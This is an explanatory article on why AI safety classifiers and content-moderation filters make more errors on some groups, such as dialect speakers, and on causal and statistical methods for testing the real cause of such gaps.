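# Why safety classifiers misjudge some groups of people, and how to test the real cause

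## What does it mean to explain a classifier's errors on one group?

A safety classifier scores text or images for harm or misuse and flags whatever scores above a threshold. Social networks use safety classifiers to find abuse in posts and comments. Chatbot companies use them to check users' requests and the chatbot's replies. These companies often use a guard model, which is a language model trained to act as a safety classifier on another model's prompts or responses. AI-text detectors, which score an essay for signs that a machine wrote it, work in much the same way, and so do many of the monitors that check an AI agent's actions during a task.

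Safety classifiers make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Researchers have reported such differences for speakers of African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, for people who write in a second language, and for users of languages other than English. These differences are fairly easy to measure but much harder to explain, because the attribute that defines the group, such as dialect, may only be correlated with the cause of the errors. If so, a fix that targets the attribute will leave the cause in place.

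### From a score to a flag

OpenAI's moderation service is a typical example. A developer sends it a piece of text or an image, and the service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or self-harm. A higher number means more confidence that the content belongs to the category. In OpenAI's own example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The service also returns a yes-or-no value called "flagged". The developer then decides whether to hide the message, pass it to a human reviewer or let it through. An older example is Google's Perspective, a toxicity scorer that researchers have tested heavily. It will stay in service until 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

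Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe a system in which a model computes a score R = f(X) from an input X, and the system flags the input if R ≥ τ, where τ (tau) is the threshold. The function f is learned in training, but a person chooses τ and must trade false alarms against missed threats. With τ at 0.7, a filter flags a threat that scores 0.9 and also a joke that scores 0.75. Raising τ to 0.8 lets the joke through, but also a veiled threat that scores 0.78. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading the model behind its service, so an unchanged threshold may start to flag different messages.

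The joke, when flagged, is a false positive, and the veiled threat, when missed, is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags; the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it does not flag. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, define both rates separately for each group. For a group *a*,

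FPR(*a*) = P(flagged | harmless, group *a*).

They call the absolute difference between two groups' rates the "level of discrimination". "Group gap" is a more neutral name, since we can't tell from the number alone where the difference comes from. The false positive rate is calculated only over harmless messages, so sending more abuse does not by itself raise a group's rate.

A classifier can have different false positive rates for different groups even when it applies the same threshold to everyone. *How AI Fails* (2025) presents a teaching tool with a slider for the threshold, and reports more false positives for posts in African American English (AAE) than for posts in standard American English at every setting. The choice of threshold τ therefore cannot explain the gap, and the cause must lie in the scores or the test data.

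### What the errors cost

False positives vary widely in how much harm they do. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, explains that when a classifier flags a biology question to the company's model Claude Fable 5, the system passes the question to a less capable model, so the user still gets help. The consequences were much worse for the people in the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, whom Instagram or Facebook had suspended, often over alleged child sexual exploitation. A shop owner lost a profile with more than 5,000 followers, a man with stage four lung cancer lost his support groups for 12 days, and a former teacher feared that the police would come to the door. Many of the users blame automated moderation. Meta, which owns both platforms, has not commented on that claim, and a human moderator had apparently confirmed the teacher's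 ban before Meta reversed it, so these cases are better evidence of the harm a wrong accusation does than of what caused it.

False negatives also harm people. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) uses the term under-moderation for a system that lets through a disproportionate amount of the harmful content aimed at certain groups. The same people can suffer from both false positives and false negatives. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), speakers of under-represented dialects and languages are more likely to have harmless messages blocked, because their ordinary speech resembles what the system treats as harm. The paper also says they are more likely to go unprotected, because abuse aimed at them takes forms that were missing from the training data. Making the filter more lenient towards such a group reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

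### The running case

Suppose a messaging platform's safety team samples messages that human reviewers have judged harmless. The team finds that the platform's filter wrongly flags 8% of those from speakers of a certain dialect and 3% of those from other users, and concludes that the dialect is the cause.

The team was right to look at the two groups separately. European Union law requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, but a single overall rate can hide a gap this large. If dialect speakers send a tenth of the harmless messages, the platform's overall false positive rate is 3.5%, which looks unremarkable.

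The team's conclusion may be right, but so far the evidence shows only that wrong flags are more common in one set of messages than in the other. The team sorted the messages by dialect, but the two sets may also differ in topic, length, the age of the writers and much else that nobody recorded.

### Four questions inside one "why"

Suppose that speakers of the dialect say "murder" to mean finishing a meal, and the filter flags the message "I murdered that curry". "Because of the dialect" could answer several questions about this flag, and evidence that it correctly answers one question may be useless for another.

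Someone may want to know which feature of the input changes the score. The team can find out by editing the message and scoring it again. If "I murdered that curry" scores 0.8 and "I finished that curry" scores 0.1, the word "murdered" made the difference, at least in that sentence. This result describes how the filter behaves now, whatever caused it to behave that way.

The reason the filter gives the word so much weight lies in how it was trained. Almost every training message with "murder" in it may have been a real threat. Or the training data may have included messages about curry that annotators who did not know the dialect labelled as violent. Either history could produce the same filter, so editing messages cannot show which one occurred, though reading the training data might.

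The feature may be more common in this group because speakers of the dialect use it more often. Or the team may have happened to draw its dialect messages from a cookery channel, in which case the sample overstates how often the word appears in the dialect.

Finally, the designers may have chosen to over-flag. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It deliberately blocked a "safety margin" of content that was very likely benign. Anyone who compared biology students with history students at that time would have found a large gap between the groups, but would have been wrong to blame a fault in training. The platform in the running case may likewise have set a low threshold for violent language after an incident and accepted the false alarms.

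All four answers can be true of the same message, but it is a mistake to treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. For example, an engineer who has shown that the word "murdered" changes the score has not shown that the training labels were sound, or that anyone weighed the consequences of the threshold.

### Confounders, mediators, proxies and shortcuts

A confounder is a factor linked to both group membership and classifier errors, which makes the group attribute look like the cause. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) uses the term in its strict sense, to mean a common cause of the two. Suppose the dialect belongs to one region, and the platform has promoted its gaming channels mainly there. People from the region are then more likely both to speak the dialect and to write about shooting somebody in a game, which the filter flags no matter who writes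 it. Region is the confounder, so a gamer from the region who switched to the standard language would still be flagged.

A mediator is a factor through which group membership affects the error. One example is the word "murder" for finishing a meal, which people use because they speak the dialect and which the filter flags. Switching to the standard language would help in this case, since the user would write "finished". The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a formal version of the distinction, which splits a gap in error rates into a direct effect of the group attribute, an indirect effect through mediators, and a spurious part from confounders.

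People disagree about what follows morally. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* argues that a correlation produced by a confounder should not count as discrimination. That seems a defensible use of the word, but dialect speakers still lose 80 harmless messages in 1,000, and the platform may owe them a better filter whatever the gap is called. A team might also use a mediator such as vocabulary as an excuse, blaming it for the errors and saying that dialect has nothing to do with them, even though vocabulary is a large part of a dialect.

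A proxy is a feature that stands in for something nobody has measured directly. The team has probably not asked its users how they speak. If it sorted them by the region setting on their phones, that setting is a proxy for dialect, and 8% is strictly the rate for phones with that setting. Garg, Masud and colleagues caution in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) that dialect can itself be a proxy for race.

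A shortcut is a feature that a classifier relies on because it correlated with the label in the training data, even though it doesn't make an item harmful. For example, if the platform gathered most of its abusive training examples from one quarrelsome forum whose members spelled "you" as "yu", as speakers of the dialect also do, the filter would treat that spelling as a sign of abuse. Real datasets are prone to shortcuts because harmful posts are rare, at most about 3% of tweets by one estimate that Garg and colleagues cite, so researchers search for them by keyword or topic and end up with lopsided collections. In one widely used dataset, a single author had written about 99% of the racist tweets.

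These four terms describe roles, and one feature can have more than one. "Yu" is a shortcut in training. It is also a mediator between the dialect and the error, because speaking the dialect leads people to write it.

### Seven rival causes and their repairs

At least seven causes could produce the 8% and the 3%, and each calls for different work.

| Cause | What it would mean in the running case | Repair |
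|---|---|---|
| Composition: the mix of item types in a group's test data | The dialect sample holds more game talk, quotations or slurs, which the filter flags in anyone's messages | Compare like with like, then improve the filter on those messages for all users |
| Wrong labels | Reviewers who did not know the dialect marked harmless training messages as abuse, or overlooked real abuse in the test sample, so that correct flags count as errors | Have people who know the dialect relabel both sets; retrain and measure again |
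| Vocabulary | Particular dialect words push the score up | Add harmless training messages that contain those words |
| Unfamiliar text | The training data held so little of the dialect that scores on it are erratic | Collect more text from speakers of the dialect |
| Translation faults | The platform translates messages into the standard language before scoring them, and the translation turns slang into threats | Fix the translation, or score the original |
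| A deliberately wide threshold | The designers set τ low to miss as little harm as possible, and harmless dialect messages land just above it more often | Reconsider the trade, or sharpen the classifier so that the margin can shrink |
| The attribute itself | Recognisable dialect raises the score whatever the message is about | Train the filter to give equal scores to versions of a message that differ only in dialect |

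Companies have tried some of these repairs. To address vocabulary, OpenAI gave its model safe examples of wording it tended to flag. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes these examples as sentences written to a hateful template, with an object such as "black blanket" in place of the group's name. Anthropic narrowed its safety margin by rewriting the classifier's rules, producing new training data and retraining. In its tests, this cut the biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%. Wrong labels are harder to fix, and Garg and colleagues see no direct way to remove them by changing the model alone.

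Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for matching the repair to the cause. They split the gap in error between groups into differences in variance, bias and noise. Variance is the part of the error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and more examples from the group can reduce it. Bias, in the statistical sense, is error that arises because the type of model is too rigid to fit both groups, and reducing it requires a different type. Noise is the error that remains because the available inputs don't contain enough information to determine the right answer. For example, "I'll murder you" may be banter between friends and a threat between strangers. More copies of the sentence won't help the classifier tell which it is, so it needs the surrounding conversation as an input. The analysis doesn't cover biased labels, so a team has to check for those separately.

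The attribute itself is the hardest of the seven causes to pin down. A dialect consists of its words, grammar and spelling, so an experimenter who removes all of those has no dialect left to test. A team can still test whether the score rises when the dialect is recognisably present, beyond the effect of any particular word. It can also check whether the filter receives some record of the user's group as an input.

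A wrong diagnosis wastes money and can do harm. If game talk produced the gap, buying 50,000 everyday dialect messages for retraining may not lower the 8% rate. The team could instead raise the threshold for dialect speakers alone until their rate fell to 3%. The rates would then match whichever of the seven causes was responsible, but the cause would remain, and the classifier would miss more of the abuse that dialect speakers send one another.

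Several causes may also each account for part of the five points. Composition is worth checking early, because it can produce a gap even when the filter treats each type of message the same way for everyone. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), for instance, one model's excess of false positives on statements about Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points once the wording was the same for every group.

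## Why can error rates differ when everyone is judged by the same rule?

In the running case, the filter flags 8% of harmless messages from dialect speakers and 3% of those from other users. A filter that takes no account of dialect could still produce this gap, even though it looks like unequal treatment. Suppose the filter flags 1% of harmless messages in plain talk and 21% of harmless messages that quote someone else's abuse, for example to complain about it, and that both rates are the same for every user.

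If 10% of the other users' harmless messages quote abuse, their false positive rate is

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 21% = 3%.

If 35% of the dialect speakers' harmless messages do, perhaps because they receive more abuse and have more of it to report, their rate is

0.65 × 1% + 0.35 × 21% = 8%.

The difference in message mix produces the whole gap. The groups differ by 25 percentage points in their share of quotations, the flag rates for quotations and plain messages differ by 20 points, and 0.25 × 20 points is 5 points. The filter could even be more lenient with dialect speakers and still flag them more often overall. If it flagged 0.8% of their plain messages and 20% of their quotations, both rates would be lower than other users' rates, but their overall rate would still be 7.5%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

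A 21% error rate on quotations is high but realistic. In the tests behind *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, the language model MiniMax M3.1 Flash misclassified 27 of 173 statements (16%) that quoted hate speech to challenge it. The errors were spread evenly across the targeted groups. Earlier, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that Perspective's toxicity score misclassified 20% (margin of error about 7.5 points) of expert-written replies to hateful claims, and that GPT-4 misclassified 9%.

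Other types of item can have the same effect. According to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), language models that label comments flag harmless ones containing at least four words such as "you" or "your" at 3.3 to 5.1 times the rate for harmless comments with no such words. A group that tends to address people directly would get more false positives than a group that writes about third parties.

### An accurate score can also produce a gap

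The errors on quotations are a fault in the filter, but a better filter may not close the gap. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of harm, so that 60% of the messages with a score of 0.6 are harmful. Suppose a filter gives only two scores, 0.1 and 0.6, is perfectly calibrated for both groups, and flags anything at or above 0.5. Each group sends 1,000 messages.

| | Other users | Dialect speakers |
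|---|---|---|
| Messages scoring 0.1 | 900 (90 harmful, 810 harmless) | 600 (60 harmful, 540 harmless) |
| Messages scoring 0.6 | 100 (60 harmful, 40 harmless) | 400 (240 harmful, 160 harmless) |
| False positive rate | 40 of 850 = 4.7% | 160 of 700 = 22.9% |
| False negative rate | 90 of 150 = 60% | 60 of 300 = 20% |

In both groups, 60% of flagged messages are harmful. The error rates differ because dialect speakers send four times as many messages like "I'll murder you", which could be banter or a threat. As a result, more of their harmless messages score above the threshold, but the filter also misses less of the abuse they send.

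The best-known real example is COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to score defendants on their risk of rearrest. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) recounts an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of defendants in one Florida county. Among those who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. Yet a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Overall, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, and Long shows how this gap in prevalence leads to different false positive rates.

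With a calibrated score, a group that sends more abuse has a higher false positive rate only when it also sends more messages that are hard to judge. Long states as a general rule that the group with the higher prevalence has the higher false positive rate, which is slightly too strong. If the other users in the table also sent 200 unmistakable threats, all scoring 1.0, the prevalence of abuse among their messages would nearly double, from 15% to 29%, but their false positive rate would stay at 4.7%.

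*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this problem infra-marginality. Whether a system holds everyone to one standard depends on what happens at the threshold, but a false positive rate averages over all harmless cases, including those far from the threshold. A higher false positive rate for one group also doesn't show that the system is worse at telling that group's harmful cases from its harmless ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model of violent reoffending from the same Florida data and measured its ranking quality (AUC), the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones, although the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants.

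Other error rates have the same problem. A team might compare the share of flags that turn out to be correct, which is the idea behind the "outcome tests" economists use to look for bias in lending and policing. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that such tests can mislead in practice for the same reason.

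Long concludes that equal false positive rates have no bearing on fairness. To equalise them, a platform would have to set different thresholds for different groups, and would then flag one person's message while passing another's that is just as likely to be harmful. The argument is persuasive if the score is calibrated to actual harm. But platforms usually check calibration against human labels. If reviewers mistake a group's harmless dialect for abuse, the group appears to send more abuse than it does, and a score that reproduces the reviewers' mistakes will look calibrated. So the claim that one group sends more abuse is an adequate explanation for its higher error rate only if somebody has checked the labels.

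### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs to work out which error rates should match across groups and which should not. The graphs have three variables: X is the model's input (here, the text of the message), Y is whether the message is harmful, and A is the group. A single-headed arrow means one variable influences another. A double-headed arrow joins A to X or Y and stands for an unrecorded factor, such as region or upbringing, that differs between the groups.

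Covariate shift has the graph A ↔ X → Y. The groups write different things, but a given text is equally likely to be harmful whoever wrote it. The quotation example and the two-score table both fit this pattern.

Under outcome shift, X → Y ↔ A, the groups write the same things in the same proportions, but the probability that a given text is harmful depends on the group. For example, a reclaimed slur can be a greeting between members of a group and an insult from an outsider. Text-only filters handle such cases badly. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of two slurs at high rates and assigned reclaimed and derogatory uses to largely the same hazard categories.

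In the other two graphs, the arrow runs from harm (Y) to text (X) instead. This direction makes sense if "harmful" refers to something that exists before the text, such as an intention to threaten. If "harmful" means that a reviewer read the text and found a breach of policy, X → Y fits better. A team has to decide which meaning it is using before it can choose a graph.

In label shift (A ↔ Y → X), one group contains more people who send threats, but threats read alike whichever group sends them, and so do harmless messages. In presentation shift (Y → X ↔ A), the groups send equal amounts of abuse but word their messages differently. Examples include "I murdered that curry" and a threat in dialect slang that outsiders wouldn't recognise.

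Pfohl and colleagues then ask what the best possible model would achieve in each setting, which rules out poor training and scarce data as causes. The following guarantees hold for a model that reads only the text.

| Setting | Does a score mean the same for both groups? | Are the false positive and false negative rates equal? | What explains the remaining differences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Not in general | The mix of texts |
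| Outcome shift | Not in general | Not in general | Neither the mix of texts nor the amount of abuse alone |
| Label shift | Not in general | Yes | The amount of abuse |
| Presentation shift | Not in general | Not in general | Neither the mix of texts nor the amount of abuse alone |

The team can use the label shift row as a test. If the groups differed only in how much abuse they sent, any text-only filter, however accurate, would have the same false positive rate for both. So if the gap between 8% and 3% is too large to be chance, label shift alone can't explain it. The other three settings, or mixtures of them, remain possible.

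If the model were told which group each user belongs to, the best possible scores would mean the same for everyone in all four settings, but equal error rates would not be guaranteed in any of them. Courts have had to choose whether to use group membership in this way. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time, and that Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men. A platform that gave a filter its users' dialect or race would face obvious objections, even if accuracy improved.

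Pfohl and colleagues checked these predictions on simulated data with 20,000 test cases per setting, and the results generally agreed. Their real-world tests used American census records to predict income and public health insurance coverage. Nobody knows the true causal graph for those records or for a platform's messages, so a team that uses the table relies on its own assumptions about how the groups differ.

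### When the sample is not what people send

This assumes that the data represent the messages people actually send. Pfohl and colleagues add a fourth variable, S, to the graphs to indicate whether an item is in the dataset, and draw an arrow to S from whatever determines whether the item is included.

If items are selected for the dataset based only on their text or group, the best possible model that is given the group still produces correct scores in the full population. If they are selected based on harmfulness alone, that model's scores will be wrong in the same way for both groups. If they are selected based on both harmfulness and group, the scores may be wrong in different ways for each group.

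One of their simulations keeps 80% of harmless items from both groups, but half of the harmful items from one group and only a quarter from the other. In moderation, this could happen if a platform collected abuse through user reports and people reported abuse in the dialect less often. In the collected data, a kind of message that is harmful half the time would appear harmful 38% of the time in the first group and 24% in the second. A filter that learned these figures perfectly would underrate abuse from the second group. A test on data collected the same way would not reveal this, so the team would have to know how the messages were collected.

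### Weighting one group's messages to match another's

If the team suspects composition, it can weight the data so that the groups have the same mix of messages, then compare them. Pfohl and colleagues choose a control variable V, such as message type, and weight each item in the whole population by the probability that an item of its type comes from the group in question.

Suppose dialect speakers send a tenth of all harmless messages. In the quotation example, they then write 28% of the harmless messages that quote abuse and 7.4% of the plain ones, so each quotation gets a weight of 0.28 and each plain message a weight of 0.074. Quotations make up 12.5% of the unweighted population and 35% of the weighted one, the same share as among dialect speakers. The false positive rate in the weighted population is 8%, which equals the dialect speakers' rate, so the mix of message types accounts for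 the whole gap.

Composition may explain only part of the gap. Suppose instead that only 20% of the dialect speakers' harmless messages quote abuse, and the filter still flags 8% of their harmless messages overall. The team could weight the other users' messages directly so that 20% of them are quotations, a variant that Pfohl and colleagues also describe. The other users' rate would rise from 3% to 5%, so composition would account for two of the five points and the other three would need a different explanation. Direct weighting is simpler but can be unstable. To match a group with 35% quotations, every quotation from another user would have to count 3.5 times, so a few unusual ones could change the result a lot.

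A bad filter can also show a difference of zero. Pfohl and colleagues point out that under covariate shift, any text-only model passes this test, however bad it is. In the quotation example, the filter wrongly flags a fifth of harmless quotations, and dialect speakers are wrongly flagged more often because they quote more.

Controlling for the entire text can make the comparison uninformative, because a dialect is often easy to recognise from the text. If the groups' messages barely overlap, the weighting selects the dialect speakers' own messages and compares the group with itself, so the difference will be close to zero whatever caused the errors. A coarser variable that both groups share, such as topic or the presence of a quotation, makes a real comparison possible but leaves other differences uncontrolled.

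### Equal rates can hide unequal treatment

A filter can also treat groups differently without producing a gap in their error rates. Suppose dialect speakers never quote abuse, and the filter flags 3% of their plain messages. Among other users, quotations still make up 10% of messages, and the filter still flags 1% of plain messages. Both groups have a false positive rate of 3%, but a plain message is three times as likely to be flagged if a dialect speaker wrote it.

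A gap can also disappear because the mix of messages changes. If the filter wrongly flags 80 of a group's 1,000 harmless messages, and the group then sends 1,667 "good morning" messages that the filter doesn't flag, the group's error rate falls from 8% to 3% even though the filter still flags the same 80 messages.

Corbett-Davies and Goel demonstrated a more troubling way to equalize false positive rates. They deliberately made their reoffending model's scores less informative for black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rate for black defendants fell as the scores got worse, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than a coin toss (0.5). The black defendants whom the model would then have detained were no longer the riskiest ones.

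Calibration can hide unfairness in a similar way. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores applicants' incomes and credit histories and scores them only by neighbourhood. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to minority neighbourhoods. A filter that gave every message in a channel the channel's average score could also be calibrated, but it would penalise polite users for other people's abusive messages.

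### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

Weighting can show how much of a gap in error rates is associated with the mix of messages, but not how group membership came to be associated with that mix. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) split the gap into parts according to the causal route behind each one. They define each part by a thought experiment, which can be restated for the running case.

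If a filter receives a record of each user's dialect, the groups' flag rates on harmless messages can differ in three ways. The direct part is the change in the flag rate when we change a standard-language user's record to "dialect speaker" and keep everything else the same. If the rate changes, the filter is reacting to the record itself. The indirect part is the change when we keep the record the same but replace the user's vocabulary with what the same person would have used as a dialect speaker. The spurious part is the difference that would remain between the groups if the dialect speakers had all spoken the standard language. It comes from confounders such as region.

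The three parts add up to the gap, whatever kind of model the classifier is:

gap = direct(0→1) − indirect(1→0) − spurious(1→0).

Here 0 stands for the standard language and 1 for the dialect. The indirect and spurious parts have minus signs because the formula measures them in the reverse direction, from dialect to standard.

The total gap in error rates doesn't show how much each part contributes to it. Zhang and Bareinboim give an extreme example in which a defendant's race, prior convictions and another demographic factor always coincide. A classifier that uses only one of these inputs has exactly the same gap whichever one it uses, because the three are interchangeable in those data. A filter that used the dialect record, one that reacted to the spelling "yu" and one that penalised gaming channels could be just as hard to tell apart.

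Reducing the total gap can make one part of it worse. In a simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim trained a classifier with a gap of −0.476 in false positive rates and a direct part of +0.381, which partly offset the other two parts. They then trained a second classifier that was required to halve the gap. It did so with no loss of accuracy, but the direct part rose to 0.620. Almost all of the reduction in the gap came from this stronger direct discrimination, which offset more of the other two parts. When they required each part to halve instead, the direct part fell to 0.191 and accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 90.1%.

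However, these parts often can't be calculated from ordinary records. For COMPAS, Zhang and Bareinboim could not estimate the direct part while the classifier used prior convictions, because convictions also influence reoffending, and adjusting for the other recorded factors cannot block that link. They had to drop convictions from the inputs. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) addresses such cases with partial identification, which looks for the range of values the data allow instead of a single number. It also isn't obvious what it would mean for the same person to have had a different race. Changing the dialect of a message is more clearly defined, and a team can test it directly.

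### Controls that remove too much or create a gap

Suppose the filter flags half of all harmless messages that contain "murder", whoever writes them, and dialect speakers use the word more often. If the team controls for the word, the gap disappears, just as it did for quotations. But here the word is a mediator, meaning that the dialect leads to errors through it, so a team that reported "no gap after adjustment" would be hiding the effect it set out to measure. The same is true of profanity, if it is more common in a dialect. The team needs to know something about the dialect to tell whether a feature is a mediator or merely correlated with the group, because the numbers look the same in both cases.

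Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, illustrate this mistake with an American employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees, and the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. Because the diploma rule produced the racial gap, a statistician who compared only employees with the same education would have found a smaller gap, even though the requirement was no more justified.

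To fix this, they adjust for a factor only to the extent that it predicts the outcome that matters. They use all the available information to estimate each person's risk, compare people with similar risk, and then check how much an unrecorded factor could change the answer. In 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City, they found that police searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. These disparities were substantially larger than those found by a standard analysis that controlled for every recorded factor.

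Similarly, a safety team could have informed reviewers read each message in context and estimate how likely it is to be harmful, then compare flag rates for messages with similar estimates. Quotations of abuse and remarks about curry would both get low estimates, so the team would treat wrongful flags on them as the filter's errors, not as a reason to excuse the gap. The estimates would still depend on reviewers who understand the dialect.

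Controlling for the wrong variable can also create a gap where there was none. Suppose the filter flags 3% of harmless messages in both groups, but the team studies only the moderation queue, which contains messages that the filter flagged or another user reported. Users report 2% of the dialect speakers' unflagged harmless messages and 10% of everyone else's. Out of 10,000 harmless messages from dialect speakers, 300 enter the queue because they were flagged and 194 because they were reported, so 61% of the harmless messages in the queue are false positives. For other users, 300 are flagged and 970 reported, so the share is 24%. The filter treated both groups alike, but entry to the queue is a common effect of flags and reports, so studying only queued messages created an association between flags and dialect.

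The false positive rate has a version of this risk too, because it is calculated only from messages labeled "harmless". Zhang and Bareinboim note that selecting cases by their true outcome makes the causes of that outcome correlated, even if they were independent before. Suppose both groups write about fighting equally often, but reviewers label such messages harmless only when they are in the standard language. None of the dialect messages labeled harmless will then be about fighting, so the filter will flag fewer of them. The team would see a smaller gap than dialect speakers actually experience.

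## How can one attribute be changed while the rest stays the same?

Weighting and adjustment can only account for recorded differences. The team can avoid this limit with an experiment in which they change one attribute of a message and score both versions, which form a matched pair. The two versions share a topic, an intention and everything else the edit leaves alone, so nobody has to list those factors first.

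In the running case, the team could take 1,000 harmless messages in the standard language and have someone rewrite each in the dialect. If the filter flags 30 of the originals and 80 of the rewrites, something in the rewriting raised the false positive rate by five points. If it flags 30 originals and 32 rewrites, the gap between the two groups, 8% versus 3%, probably comes from what they write about.

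Even if rewriting a message in dialect changes the classifier's judgment, the dialect may not be the cause. The person rewriting it may also make it longer, ruder or more casual. To check, the team needs a control rewrite that keeps the original dialect, which measures the effect of rewriting by itself.

### Swapping one word in a fixed sentence

The simplest way to make matched pairs is to fill a blank in a sentence with the names of different groups. HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test statements for hate speech classifiers, contains hundreds of these templates. *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, by Wang and Song, uses the 421 whose versions differ only in which of seven groups they name: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. The groups are the people a statement is about, not the people who wrote it. HateCheck labels 325 of these templates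 hateful and 96 harmless, whichever group fills the blank.

For each group *g*, they calculated an excess error:

Δ(*g*) = average over templates *t* of [ e(*t*, *g*) − (1/6) × Σ e(*t*, *h*) ].

Here e(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the model misjudges template *t* with group *g* named in it, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the six other groups *h*. If a model misses a hateful template only when it is about women, that template adds 1 to the total for women. If the model misses it for every group, the template adds nothing, because the sentence is hard whichever group it names.

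All four language models in the test performed very well overall, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, equivalent to 27 extra misses in 325 templates. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash, and 1.6 and 0.6 points for the other two models. The 0.6-point gap could be due to chance.

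The models also had to give a reason for each decision. Hy4 judged "I really can't stand women like you" not hateful because it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When the same sentence was about trans people, Hy4 classified it as hate speech that targeted them for their gender identity. Wang and Song searched the reasons for both kinds of phrase and found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but got right for other groups, and in 9 of the 16 for DeepSeek. A model's stated reason may not describe the computation that produced its answer, so the contrast suggests a cause but doesn't prove it.

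The models may have misjudged women because the prompt didn't say that women are a protected group. Wang and Song tested this by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex, to the prompt. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. The definition does not list immigrants, and Hy4's excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 evidently used the definition, so a missing instruction is a poor explanation for its errors on women.

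However, a template can keep the wording constant while the meaning changes. One template is a threat to murder "that woman". English speakers say "that woman" about almost any woman they are quarreling with, whereas someone who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention the trait. A reader could reasonably see group hatred in the second threat and a personal dispute in the first, even though HateCheck labels both hateful. This difference can't explain all the errors, because Hy4 also missed statements such as "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about the whole group.

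The gap in false positives, by contrast, came mostly from differences in the kinds of statements tested for each group. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the shared templates, the excess shrank to 3.6 points, or three or four of the 96 harmless templates. Of GLM's 13 false positives on statements about Black people, 8 contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. People who use those words would still have their messages removed, but a template test can't measure that harm because it has to leave out statements with no equivalent for other groups.

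### Rewriting whole messages

Changing a message's dialect takes more than filling in a blank in a template, because dialects differ in grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary. Researchers have swapped single words in African American English (AAE) tweets, but this tests only vocabulary. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.4, to rewrite whole prompts in five varieties of English. They started with 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts for image generators, all in standard American English, and ran the resulting 23,080 rewrites through three text filters: NSFW-T, an open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

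| | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | LatentGuard: harmful prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| AAE | +16.8 points | +15.1 | −3.1 |
| Chicano English | +28.2 | +7.9 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | +5.7 | +4.7 | −1.5 |
| Indian English | +0.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | +4.4 | −4.6 |

NSFW-T flagged far more harmless prompts in Chicano English and AAE than in standard English, while OpenAI's service missed more harmful prompts in every dialect except Indian English, where the change was negligible. LatentGuard flagged more of the harmful prompts, which means fewer false negatives, although Kim and colleagues describe this result as over-flagging. On harmless prompts, LatentGuard's false positive rate was 3.8% for standard English and rose by at most 4.8 percentage points for the dialects.

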